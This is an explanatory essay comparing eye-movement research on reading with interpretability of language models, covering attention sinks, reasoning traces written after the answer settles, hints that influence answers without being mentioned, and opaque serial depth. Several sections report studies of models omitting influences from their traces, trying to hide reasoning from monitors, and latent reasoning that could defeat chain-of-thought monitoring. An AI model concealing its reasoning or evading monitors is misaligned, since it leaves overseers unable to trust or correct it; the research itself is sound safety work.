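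Later research doesn't clearly confirm the longer fixations either. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* (Mézière, Hautala and colleagues, 2025) combined 16 datasets and compared 11 measures. Only two differed reliably between mind wandering and attentive reading. When their minds wandered, readers skipped more words, by 0.24 standardised units (95% interval 0.07–0.40), and made fewer fixations per word, by 0.90 units (0.30–1.50). Their average fixation was 0.41 units longer, but the interval included zero (−0.11 to 0.92). Gaze duration, the measure with the most data, hardly differed.

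Even for the two reliable differences, the evidence is partly circular. Most of the studies asked readers whether their minds were wandering, but in one, expert raters judged this from children's eye movements. That study supplied two of the four datasets on fixations per word and two of the seven on skipping. If the raters took sparse fixations as a sign of mindless reading, the children they picked would necessarily have made fewer fixations.

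Mézière and colleagues then tested sensitivity to words directly in their own data from 56 people, who read passages of a novel in Finnish and reported whether they were on task. People skipped more words when their minds wandered, and the increase was largest for long and rare words, which attentive readers usually fixate. The effect of word length on skipping was about 14% smaller than in attentive reading, and the effect of frequency was about 10% smaller. These differences were statistically reliable, but people evidently still responded to length and frequency nearly as strongly as when they were attentive. They may have kept recognising words without following the story, or drifted in and out of attention within a paragraph.

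### Reading without words

In pretend reading, people move their eyes as if they were reading, but there are no words to read. The experiments with strings of z's described earlier used one version of this task. In another, Luke and Henderson (2016), in *The Influence of Content Meaningfulness on Eye Movements across Tasks*, replaced every letter with a block shape and kept the layout the same. They asked 40 people to read ordinary paragraphs and to pretend to read the block versions.

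Fixations averaged 206 milliseconds on real text and 255 on the blocks, which gave people nothing to understand. If a longer fixation always meant more language processing, we would expect shorter fixations on the blocks. The usual explanations are that people linger because they can't identify anything, or that meaningful text helps readers move on.

The average conceals a difference between fixations. Luke and Henderson fitted each person's fixation durations with a bell curve plus an exponential tail, whose two averages add up to the overall average:

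| | Bell curve | Tail | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 139 ms | 66 ms | 205 ms |
| Block shapes | 148 ms | 101 ms | 249 ms |

About 80% of the increase came from the tail, so most fixations were about as long as in real reading and a minority were much longer. We could not tell from one typical fixation of 200 milliseconds whether the person was reading a news story or a row of blocks.

When people pretend to read text whose words have been replaced by blocks, it isn't clear what they are doing, so we can learn little about mind-wandering from these experiments. The experiments could still provide a useful baseline. Each block takes up the same space as the word it replaced, so researchers could assign it that word's frequency and test whether frequency "affects" fixations. Any effect would have to come from the layout.

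### Forced fixations

An attentive reader can also look at a word without processing it. In the E-Z Reader model, a reader can cancel a planned saccade only until the final stage of preparation. Someone who recognises the next word in preview just after that point no longer needs to look at it, but their eyes will go there anyway, which researchers call a forced fixation.

*When your mind skips what your eyes fixate* (2018) used the boundary method to find out which word readers take in when they fixate a word without processing it. The screen showed a word such as "phone" beside the fixated word and changed it to "scarf" when the reader's eyes moved on. Readers then answered a question about the sentence. Those who had skipped the word, or fixated it for no more than 100 milliseconds, were more likely to report "phone" than "scarf". The eye tracker therefore recorded some readers looking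 at "scarf" when they had understood "phone".

In ordinary reading, the word doesn't change, so a forced fixation causes no misunderstanding and can't be identified from the record. Such short fixations are also uncommon. In a related experiment with 24 readers, either the previewed word or the fixated word later turned out to make no sense in the sentence. Only the fixated word's implausibility affected how readers understood the sentence, which suggests they usually take in the word they look at.

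Fixation duration alone is therefore a poor test of whether someone is reading, because it can be long when there are no words and normal when the reader's mind is wandering. A better test is whether the eyes respond to the content, for example by staying longer on "hydrangeas" than on an equally long common word. In a forced fixation, the eyes respond to the wrong content, because the reader has already processed the word in preview. But we can measure this sensitivity only by comparing many fixations across many words.

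### Why attention heads need somewhere to put their weight

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 at every position, even if no earlier token is useful. A head can still add little to the output by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is very short, which makes that token an attention sink.

For example, suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to another token whose value vector has length 2. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the other token contributes one of length 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The sink's contribution is a fifth as large as the other token's, even though its weight is four times as large.

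The weight on the sink still affects the output, because it leaves less for the other token. The table compares this case with two others. In the first, we block the sink, so the other token gets all the weight. In the second, the head puts almost all the weight on the sink.

| | Weight on sink | Weight on other token | Sink's contribution | Other token's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
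| Sink blocked | – | 1 | – | 2.00 |
| Head nearly off | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.02 |

Blocking the sink makes the other token's contribution five times as large, even though the sink itself supplied little content. In the last row, the head adds a vector of length at most 0.12, so it barely changes the residual stream. A large weight on a sink is therefore best read as a sign that the head is doing little at this position, rather than as information about the token receiving the weight.

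*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One attention head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the start of the text. In the paper's example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head leaves a position almost unchanged when it attends to the start token.

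This use of attention is very common. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B puts almost 80% of its attention on the start token. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help by slowing the mixing of information between positions, which would otherwise make the vectors too similar in a deep network. To test this, they made a small change to a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", and measured how far the effect spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the start token. However, the model had presumably learned to rely on that token, so some of the extra spread may come from the unfamiliar input.

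### How sinks form

Many models form an attention sink at the first position even without a start token, whose lack of meaning makes it an obvious place for one. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the first position being able to attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Later positions average several value vectors that point in partly different directions, which makes their output shorter.

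They show this with a simplified model in which every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine similarity α to a shared direction. The expected squared length of a head's output is then:

squared length = α² + (1 − α²) × sum of the squared weights

The first position has one weight of 1, so its squared length is 1. A position that spreads its attention equally over four tokens has four weights of 0.25, whose squares add up to 0.25. If α is 0.5, its squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44, so its length is about 0.66. In Llama-3.1-8B without the start token, the measured length in the first layer fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.73 at the fifth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth.

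The feedforward blocks then detect this difference and turn the vector at the first position into a very long one that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. This takes only two layers, and heads in later layers can then attend to that direction. The sink can still have short value vectors, because the model rescales each position's vector to a standard length before computing its values.

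Peng and colleagues also removed the start token to see whether the sink depended on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, from the third layer onwards, about 95% of heads put more than 0.3 of their weight on the first position with or without the token. When the token was removed, the weight went to whatever word now came first. In Mistral-7B, removing the token cut the share of such heads across all layers from 87% to 2%, so its sink depended on the token itself. The researchers attribute this to Mistral's design, in which later tokens can attend only to a window of recent text that excludes the first position.

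The Llama result is the closest parallel to a wandering reader's insensitivity. If a head's weight on the first word stays the same when we replace the word, we can't learn anything about the word's meaning from the weight. The parallel is limited because the wandering reader has lost track of the text, whereas the head may be doing what training shaped it to do. Performance improved when Peng and colleagues trained models with methods that made the sink form sooner.

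### Sinks that carry information

Researchers disagree about how much information attention sinks contribute. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* concludes that they mainly store surplus attention and may contribute nothing to the content that heads pass on. *Attention Sinks* reports a more active role, especially for sinks beyond the first token. In its account, a sink tags the tokens that attend to it by adding a common direction to their vectors, and later parts of the network can use the tag to retrieve those tokens. Probes could read meaningful information from the tags, such as whether a statement was true.

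These findings can both be right if they concern different sinks. The first position can't contain information about later words because it can't attend to them, but a later comma or full stop can contain information about the words before it. This doesn't settle whether later sinks help. Peng and colleagues cite experiments in which suppressing them improved performance, and a probe can detect a tag that the model never uses.

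A head can also use a token as a sink in some texts but not others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found this in small transformers trained on an artificial task, where heads became sinks only for inputs from some domains. We would therefore have to check for sink heads in each new text, rather than list them once and ignore them from then on.

### Text written after the answer

In a reasoning trace, the equivalent of mindless reading would be text that describes reasoning after the model has settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* measured how often this happens in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. The researchers divided each trace into steps and asked two yes-or-no questions at the end of each.

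1. Has the model committed to the answer internally? They used the logit lens, which takes the vector from a layer and converts it directly into probabilities for the next token, as the model normally does only after the last layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3.
2. Has the text reached the answer? They searched the trace so far for the correct answer, word for word or in an equivalent form.

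A step counts as aligned if, by that step, the lens has passed 0.3 and the text has stated the answer, or if neither has happened. Suppose that in a trace of ten steps, the lens passes 0.3 at step 3 and the text states the answer at step 8. Steps 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 are aligned and the other five are not, so the alignment is 50%.

The percentage averaged 61.9% across models and problem sets. It varied much more between problem sets than between models. It ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, which involves finding paths through a graph, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge.

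The researchers then sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58.0%, was the "confabulated step", in which the probability of the answer hardly changes. The researchers interpret these steps as written after the answer had settled. In one trace on a ProsQA problem, the answer's probability under the lens was above 0.8 from the first step, but the model wrote more than 30 further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path".

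Boppana and colleagues also found early answers on easier questions using trained probes, so the phenomenon is probably real. Estimates of how common it is depend on whether the logit lens and the text search measure what the researchers intended.

### What the timing measure can miss

The lens tracks the correct answer, not the one the model eventually gives. If a model settles on a wrong answer before it writes anything, the correct answer's probability may stay low throughout. Every step then counts as aligned if the trace never mentions the correct answer, even though the text may only justify a decision made at the start. If the trace mentions the correct answer only to reject it, every later step counts as a mismatch.

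The lens also reads the next token, which may differ from what the model has worked out. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It wrote an inequality showing that the value was at least 16, but the lens gave that answer a probability of 0. The probability was 1 only at the next step, when the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16". The researchers acknowledge that the lens may capture commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

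Searching the text for the answer has the opposite problem, because a simple search can count an answer the model hasn't chosen. For example, a model that lists the options of a multiple-choice question has written down the correct one, but someone reading the trace would not say that it had reached an answer.

In eight of the models, changing the threshold from 0.3 to anything between 0.1 and 0.5 moved the average alignment by less than 0.3 percentage points. The exact threshold therefore matters little, but the measure could still be measuring the wrong thing.

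The definition of a confabulated step causes a larger difficulty. It requires a mismatch and a change in probability of less than 0.02, but not a high probability. A step would count even if the lens stayed at 0.01 after the correct answer had appeared in the text. The researchers estimate that 85.4% of confabulated steps come from traces where the internal commitment did not precede the written answer by at least two steps, which leaves little room for a long stretch of writing between them. Many of the 58.0% were therefore probably not written after the answer had settled. That description better fits the 1,704 steps discussed earlier, where the answer's probability averaged 0.85.

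The results on ProsQA also show that a trace can be useful even when alignment is low. Alignment was below 37% for every model, yet accuracy rose from near zero when models answered directly to above 94% when they wrote a trace. If the models had known the answers at the start, they should have been able to give them without the trace. Across models and problem sets, traces tended to help more where alignment was lower (a correlation of −0.42), but the correlation was +0.09 when ProsQA was excluded.

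### Replacing the text

The researchers also tested whether the content of confabulated steps affects the answer. They took 1,733 traces in which confabulation was the only type of mismatch their detectors found, and replaced one confabulated step in each with text of the same length from a different trace. They left the rest of the trace unchanged and had the model give its answer. For comparison, they did the same to a neighbouring step and to a random one.

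| Step replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Confabulated step | −0.2 points |
| Neighbouring step | −2.0 points |
| Random step | −2.1 points |

The first change could easily be due to chance, but the other two were statistically reliable. The confabulated steps mattered less than the others, but replacing any single step did little damage, which makes sense if the rest of the trace contains enough information to recover the answer. The experiment doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the model "actively ignored" the confabulated text, because a model can use a step and still get the same information elsewhere.

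The average also combines opposite effects. Replacing the step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and raised it by 9.7 points on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects. Both changes were statistically reliable, so the text evidently affected some answers on both tasks. An average near zero therefore doesn't show that the text had no effect.

In a second test, the researchers cut the trace off at a confabulated step and asked the model for the answer. They chose the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so we would expect more correct answers there than at a random step. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The advantage over nearby steps disappeared on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

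Adding text that describes checking may help a model even if it doesn't check its work. When the researchers added "Wait, let me verify each step..." to finished traces and let the models continue, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on 40 graduate-level science questions rose from 10% to 62.5%. The second pass may have helped simply by producing a usable answer. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so a score of 10% suggests that many of the original traces never produced one. On PrOntoQA, the same prompt reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 65%.

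### Testing whether a trace responds to content

The reading experiments suggest a different test, which doesn't depend on when the answer settles. Researchers could check whether what the model writes in a step depends on the content that the step is supposed to process. If a model really checks sums, what it writes should differ between right and wrong ones.

Researchers could collect 200 traces in which a model has just written a correct sum and is about to check it, and change the result in half of them. The errors should be plausible, such as 47 × 6 = 292 instead of 282, so that the model can't spot them without doing the arithmetic. They would then let the model write its check and count how often it reports a mistake:

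sensitivity = share of wrong sums it reports as mistakes − share of correct sums it reports as mistakes

If the model flags 60 of the 100 wrong sums and 5 of the 100 correct ones, its sensitivity is 55 percentage points. If it flags 5 of each, its sensitivity is zero, however careful the text sounds. We subtract the flags on correct sums because a model that often writes "wait, that's wrong" would catch many errors by chance. For the same reason, reading studies compare fixations on rare and common words rather than just checking whether fixations on rare words are long.

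This test measures whether the check responds to the sum, not whether the final answer depends on the check. A model might report an error and still give the answer it had already reached, or it might use the correct number without mentioning the error. Researchers could look for the second case by also counting how often the model continues with the right number.

An intermediate result would be ambiguous. A sensitivity of 30 points could mean that the model checks every sum superficially, or that it checks some properly and merely writes about checking the others. The Pittsburgh results on mindless reading are ambiguous in the same way, because the students whose minds wandered may have switched repeatedly between reading and daydreaming. Researchers can run a model's check many times from the same point, which is impossible with a reader. If the model nearly always catches some errors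 and almost never catches others, a uniform superficial check is unlikely. They could also compare the model's sensitivity on sums before and after the point where a probe can read the final answer. If the model writes only for show after that point, its sensitivity should fall there.

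## Processing that leaves no signal

Someone can read "The gardener watered the hydrangeas" without fixating on the second "the" and still understand the sentence. If the completeness premise were true, this would be impossible, because readers would process only the words they fixate on. Similarly, information may reach a model's answer by a route that attention weights don't capture, and a reasoning trace may omit something the answer depends on.

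### Skipped words

Readers skip up to a third of the words on their first pass through a text. At Rayner's average rates, someone reading 60 content words and 40 function words, like "the" and "of", would skip about 9 of the content words and 26 of the function words, so roughly three quarters of the skipped words would be function words. Word length influences skipping the most, but among words of the same length, readers skip common and predictable ones more often.

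Rayner argues that readers process a skipped word mostly during the fixation before the skip and partly during the one after it. In the boundary experiment with "phone" and "scarf", readers who skipped the word were more likely to report "phone", which they could have seen only in preview. But the fixation record looks the same whether a reader recognised the blurred letters, guessed the word from context or missed it.

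The next fixation doesn't show whether a skipped word was processed either. After a skip, the eyes land further to the left in the next word than after an ordinary saccade, as if readers were staying close to the skipped word to finish processing it. But they also land further left after skipping a meaningless string of x's.

### Covert attention

People can also pay attention to something without moving their eyes to it, which psychologists call covert attention. *Eye-Movement Suppression in the Visual World Paradigm* (Laurinavichyute, Ziubanova and Lopukhina, 2024) describes an experiment by Salverda and Altmann in which people looked at a cross between two pictures and reported when one of the pictures moved slightly. They also heard words they had been asked to ignore. They responded fastest when the word named the picture that moved and slowest when it named the other one, so the words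 had evidently drawn their attention toward the named picture. Yet they kept their eyes on the cross in 90% of trials. In Rayner's view, readers don't deliberately separate attention from gaze in this way.

### Listening without looking

In the visual world paradigm, people listen to speech while looking at a set of pictures, and researchers record where they look as they hear each word. Listeners tend to look at whatever the speaker is naming, so researchers often use the timing of these looks to study how quickly people understand speech.

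Laurinavichyute and colleagues tested whether people can understand speech without these looks. They played short stories to 159 native speakers of Russian. Each story had three characters and a location, such as an actress, an athlete and a card sharper in a casino, and a picture of each appeared in a corner of the screen. About half of the participants just listened. The others were told to avoid looking at whatever the narrator was talking about. For each noun, the researchers recorded whether people looked at the matching picture during a window that started and ended 200 milliseconds later than the noun, to allow time for planning a saccade.

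In the first experiment, people who avoided the pictures might have stopped listening, so the second experiment added a yes-or-no comprehension question after every story. The first three rows of the table combine both experiments, and the last row covers only the second experiment.

| | Free viewing | Told not to look |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the named picture | 58% | 18% |
| Moved their eyes to it if not already there | 38% | 12% |
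| Time spent on it when they looked | 369 ms | 329 ms |
| Correct answers | 85% | 81% |

The instruction removed about two thirds of the looks but lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Guessing would give 50%, so people lost about a ninth of their above-chance accuracy. They mostly looked at the mouse pointer in the centre of the screen or at empty space.

People who tried harder to understand didn't look more, either. Among those who could look freely, people who expected questions looked at the named picture about 12 percentage points less often than people who didn't.

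One question per story can't show that people processed every noun, or that they did so as quickly as usual. They also couldn't suppress their eye movements completely. Salverda and Altmann's participants looked at an unnamed picture in only about 4–6% of trials, so the words probably caused most of the remaining 18%. Still, if language learners look at the right picture less often than native speakers, that alone doesn't show that they understand less.

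### Answers without a reasoning trace

Researchers can test what a language model can do without a reasoning trace by making it answer immediately. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) started the model's reply with "The final answer is:" and measured the probability of each option. They tested four open models with up to 31 billion parameters on two medical diagnosis tasks and on guessing an Olympic athlete's sport from facts such as height and weight. The models did much better on all three tasks with a trace.

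How much a trace helps depends on the task. Models needed one to solve the path-finding problems in ProsQA, but not to answer most of Cox and colleagues' yes-or-no questions.

In December 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt measured this ability by how long a person would need to solve the same problems. Claude Opus 4.5, answering immediately, solved about half of the mathematics problems that would take a typical contestant in a US school competition three and a half minutes. That time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times. If its estimates were all too high or too low by the same factor, correcting them would change the three and a half minutes but not the doubling time.

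Newer models do more without a reasoning trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card for OpenAI's Astra model, reports that Astra is much better than its predecessor, Sol, at both reasoning without a trace and controlling what it writes in one.

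### Planted hints

A model's reasoning trace may leave out something that decided the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which explained their answers step by step but were not reasoning models. In some tests the researchers suggested a wrong answer, and in others they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right one was always A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, and the models' explanations almost never mentioned the suggestion or the reordering.

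In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found higher rates. On average, they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in Chen's study, so the difference may come from the hints, the questions or the way the researchers judged the traces, rather than from models becoming more open.

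The choice of judge matters a great deal. The study used Claude Sonnet as its main judge and a two-stage pipeline as an alternative:

| Judge | Average of all 12 models | OLMo-3-7B-Think | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 69.7% | 56.9% | 81.0% |
| Two-stage pipeline | 82.6% | 80.2% | 71.9% |

The larger OLMo model acknowledged hints more often than the smaller one according to Sonnet, but less often according to the pipeline. We can't say which model is more open until we decide what counts as an acknowledgement.

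A hint can influence the answer without appearing in the trace because it stays in the model's input, where attention heads can draw on it directly as the model writes its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the trace, whereas in faithful reasoning the prompt influences the answer through the trace. Following a hint takes very little computation, so tests that use hints are a poor guide to problems that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning.

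### The bottleneck argument

The listeners in Laurinavichyute's study heard the words, so they could look anywhere. Readers have to identify words by sight, and sharp vision covers only about eight letters, so they must look at or close to nearly every long word. Eye movements track reading because of this limit. People viewing a scene can take in useful information from a wider area, and their saccades average 4–5 degrees, compared with the 2 degrees typical of reading.

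Written reasoning may be a similar bottleneck for language models. The argument has four premises:

1. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones.
2. The model can therefore use a result from a late layer in its early layers only by writing a token and reading it back in.
3. Some problems need more dependent steps than the layers allow.
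4. The written tokens mean roughly the same to the model as they do to people, because the model learned their meaning from human text.

If these are true, a model that solves such a problem must write down some of its intermediate results, and people should be able to read them.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can compute between readable tokens. It counts only the steps that have to happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. A search can't be shortened like this if each step depends on what the previous one found.

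Opaque serial depth is the number of consecutive operations on the longest path that passes through no readable token. For Gemma 3 27B reading *T* tokens, it is at most:

depth = 11,322 + 20 × log₂(T)

At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, this gives 11,662 operations. Doubling the text adds only 20, so a longer prompt hardly increases how far the model can reason before it has to write something. Each operation can be a single addition or multiplication, so one step of human reasoning may require many of them.

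The third premise has good theoretical support. Under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits can't solve certain planning problems that a computer can solve step by step in a reasonable time. Nwadike and colleagues add that a trace limited to a fixed number of steps would have the same weakness as a fixed number of layers, because a search may need more steps than the limit allows.

### Whether harder tasks give closer tracking

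If the argument is right, reasoning traces should reveal more when models need them. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, the text lagged less behind the model's internal answer on harder questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also notes that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

The most direct evidence comes from another 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues. They chose tasks that models could do well only with a trace, then tried to get the models to hide their reasoning from a monitor. The models struggled to do the tasks well while hiding their reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces were readable, but expect developers could eventually train a model to do both, since a transformer can in principle hide its computation in innocent-looking text.

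A task can also be hard without requiring many dependent steps. Someone may need years of study to know the name of an obscure enzyme, but a model that has learned it can recall it in one pass. Researchers should therefore compare the model's performance with and without a trace instead of relying on how hard people find the question.

### More computation in each pass

The amount of computation that models can do between tokens varies between models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent open models, mostly in line with the number of layers. A larger model isn't always deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gave a depth of 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but 4,096 for a model with 91 billion parameters that uses only 11 billion of them for each token.

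But depth only sets an upper limit on what a model can do in one pass. Pachocki and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn to make better use of the same number of layers. A newer model may therefore solve a problem without a reasoning trace, even if an earlier model with the same architecture needed one.

### Reasoning in internal vectors

A model could avoid the bottleneck altogether by feeding its internal vectors back into its first layer instead of converting them into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and its unreadable medium is sometimes called "neuralese". Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how opaque depth grows in different designs, with *L* layers, *T* tokens of text and vectors of length *D*:

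| Design | Opaque depth, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning with *N* internal steps | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Permanent memory made of vectors | No limit set by L, T or D |

If Gemma 3 27B could take 1,000 latent steps, its opaque depth could rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. This would be like a reader having sharp vision across the whole page and no longer needing to look at each word in turn.

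This became a practical concern in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that runs some of a model's layers repeatedly. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, didn't deny this but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra must still write down much of its reasoning on long problems, because a factor of two is far smaller than the thousandfold increase in the example above.

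Several critics were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. They feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how models reason (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

Measuring opaque depth also requires deciding which tokens are readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-understandable material, if the model hasn't gained new kinds of output such as vectors, and if nobody has trained it to use the tokens as a code for something else. Without the last condition, a developer could disguise latent reasoning by translating vectors into ordinary words and back.

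Their measure deliberately ignores the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if that training makes a trace illegible. A model with low opaque depth must still write things down to solve a long problem, but people may not be able to understand what it writes.

### Necessary traces that omit an influence

Bürger and colleagues found a different problem, in which a model needs its trace but the trace omits a fact that affects the answer. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without it. This rules out traces that only justify an answer the model had already reached.

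They then removed one fact at a time from the prompt, sampling up to 2,000 traces with the fact and up to 2,000 without it. From the difference they calculated how often the fact must have influenced a correct answer:

minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 10/50, or 20%, of its correct answers. The traces should then use the fact as a reason at least 20% of the time. A language model judged whether each trace used the fact this way, and traces that only repeated it didn't count.

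When Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid disease, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the reasoning trace was necessary, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never included either as a reason.

The model might have needed the trace for other parts of the diagnosis and used the patient's sex only at the end. To check this, the researchers took traces written without the fact and found the point where the answer settled. They then added the fact to the prompt, kept the trace and its internal state unchanged, and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come from changes in the trace, although the model didn't give the fact as a reason.

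The result shows a gap in the bottleneck argument. Even if a model has to write down its intermediate results, it can leave out some of what influenced them. Something similar may happen in reading. Someone who expects an article to be satire may interpret every sentence differently, but no single fixation shows that expectation.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reveal an influence if the model needs many consecutive passes to process that particular influence. This could explain why Emmons found that models struggled to hide their reasoning, while Qwen3-8B could leave out the patient's sex. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiments covered only harmless tasks and fairly small models.

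### Low weights and missing sentences

A low attention weight is weak evidence that a token didn't matter, because another head may have used the token or an earlier layer may have copied its content to another position. In the rollout example, "The" made up 22% of the final mixture at "turned" even though the second layer gave it almost no weight.

Small attention weights can also add up. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.3 to one token and 0.002 to each of the 200 tokens in a paragraph. Only the single token would stand out on a heat map, but the paragraph gets 0.4 in total. If all the value vectors have the same length and those in the paragraph point in the same direction, the paragraph contributes more to the head's output than the single token does.

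We learn more from a sentence's absence from a reasoning trace if the model would normally have written it. Seed-1.6-Flash didn't mention the hint in about 60% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, so a trace that omits the hint is weak evidence that the model ignored it. A missing calculation is more informative if the model can't do that calculation without writing. Suppose a model never multiplies two six-digit numbers correctly without a trace, but gets the right product after a trace that contains no working. It probably either found the answer elsewhere, such as in the prompt, or used seemingly unrelated words in the trace as working space.

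## Whether more allocation means more processing

Suppose a language model writes 200 tokens of reasoning on one algebra problem and 800 on another. If models usually write more on harder problems, the second problem is probably harder. A correlation between trace length and difficulty across hundreds of problems supports that inference, but it does not support the claim that the model did four times as much work on the second problem. The model could have spent the extra 600 tokens repeating itself. The correlation also does not support the claim that the extra work was checking, even if the trace often contains "wait, let me check".

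The premise about amount conflates these claims for fixations and attention weights as well. People look longer at rare words than at common ones, but they can also look longer when their minds wander.

### Gaze during memory retrieval

In *Eye Movements Do Not Reflect Retrieval Processes* (2004), Anderson, Bothell and Douglass tested whether gaze shows what someone is retrieving from memory. Participants learned facts that linked people to places, such as "The lawyer is in the park". Some people and places appeared in more facts than others. Psychologists call the number of facts a person or place appears in its fan, and a larger fan makes a fact slower to recognise. In a later recognition test, participants looked more often at facts with a large fan, and each gaze lasted longer, so gaze did reflect difficulty.

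If gaze duration also showed which association people were retrieving, a lawyer who appeared in many facts should mainly have lengthened gazes at "lawyer", and likewise for "park". The researchers found no such difference. The order in which participants looked at the two words was also unrelated to which word's fan had the larger effect.

They explained this with a model in which retrieval runs independently of the eyes, and it fitted the distribution of gaze durations. In such a model, harder facts can still get more gazes, and longer ones on average, even though retrieval doesn't affect when the eyes move. In an example with invented numbers, someone's eyes switch between "lawyer" and "park" every 400 milliseconds. If they answer after 600 milliseconds, the eye tracker records gazes of 400 and 200, an average of 300. If the fact is harder to retrieve and they answer after 1,000, it records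 gazes of 400, 400 and 200, an average of 333.

Anderson's theory of memory, ACT-R, gives a reason for this independence. In the theory, both words activate the fact at the same time. In a simple version where they count equally, and leaving out the time to read the words and respond:

retrieval time is proportional to √(person's fan × place's fan)

If the lawyer appears in three facts and the park in one, retrieval takes about 1.7 (√3) times as long as when each appears in only one. The formula does not depend on which word the person is looking at.

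The result may not carry over to reading. Once people have read "lawyer" and "park", looking at the words again gives them no new information, whereas each fixation on a new sentence supplies letters they need. Reichle and colleagues suggest that models of eye movements in reading may describe a specialised skill that has little in common with other tasks. But the experiment shows that total looking time can be a good measure of difficulty even when where someone looks is a poor guide to what they are thinking about.

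### Where the eyes land in a word

Some differences in fixation time come from the control of the eye muscles. Nuthmann (2005), in *The "Where" and "When" of Eye Fixations in Reading*, confirmed that fixations at the centre of a word last longer than fixations near its edges. This is surprising because the centre is the best place to fixate for recognising a word, and readers who land there are the least likely to need a second fixation.

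She proposes that many fixations near the edges come from saccades that just missed a neighbouring word. The brain immediately starts planning a new saccade, which cuts the fixation short. These errors are most common near the edges, so they lower the average duration there. A short fixation on the first letter of "hydrangeas" may therefore mean that the reader was aiming at the word before it, so we can't conclude that "hydrangeas" was easy.

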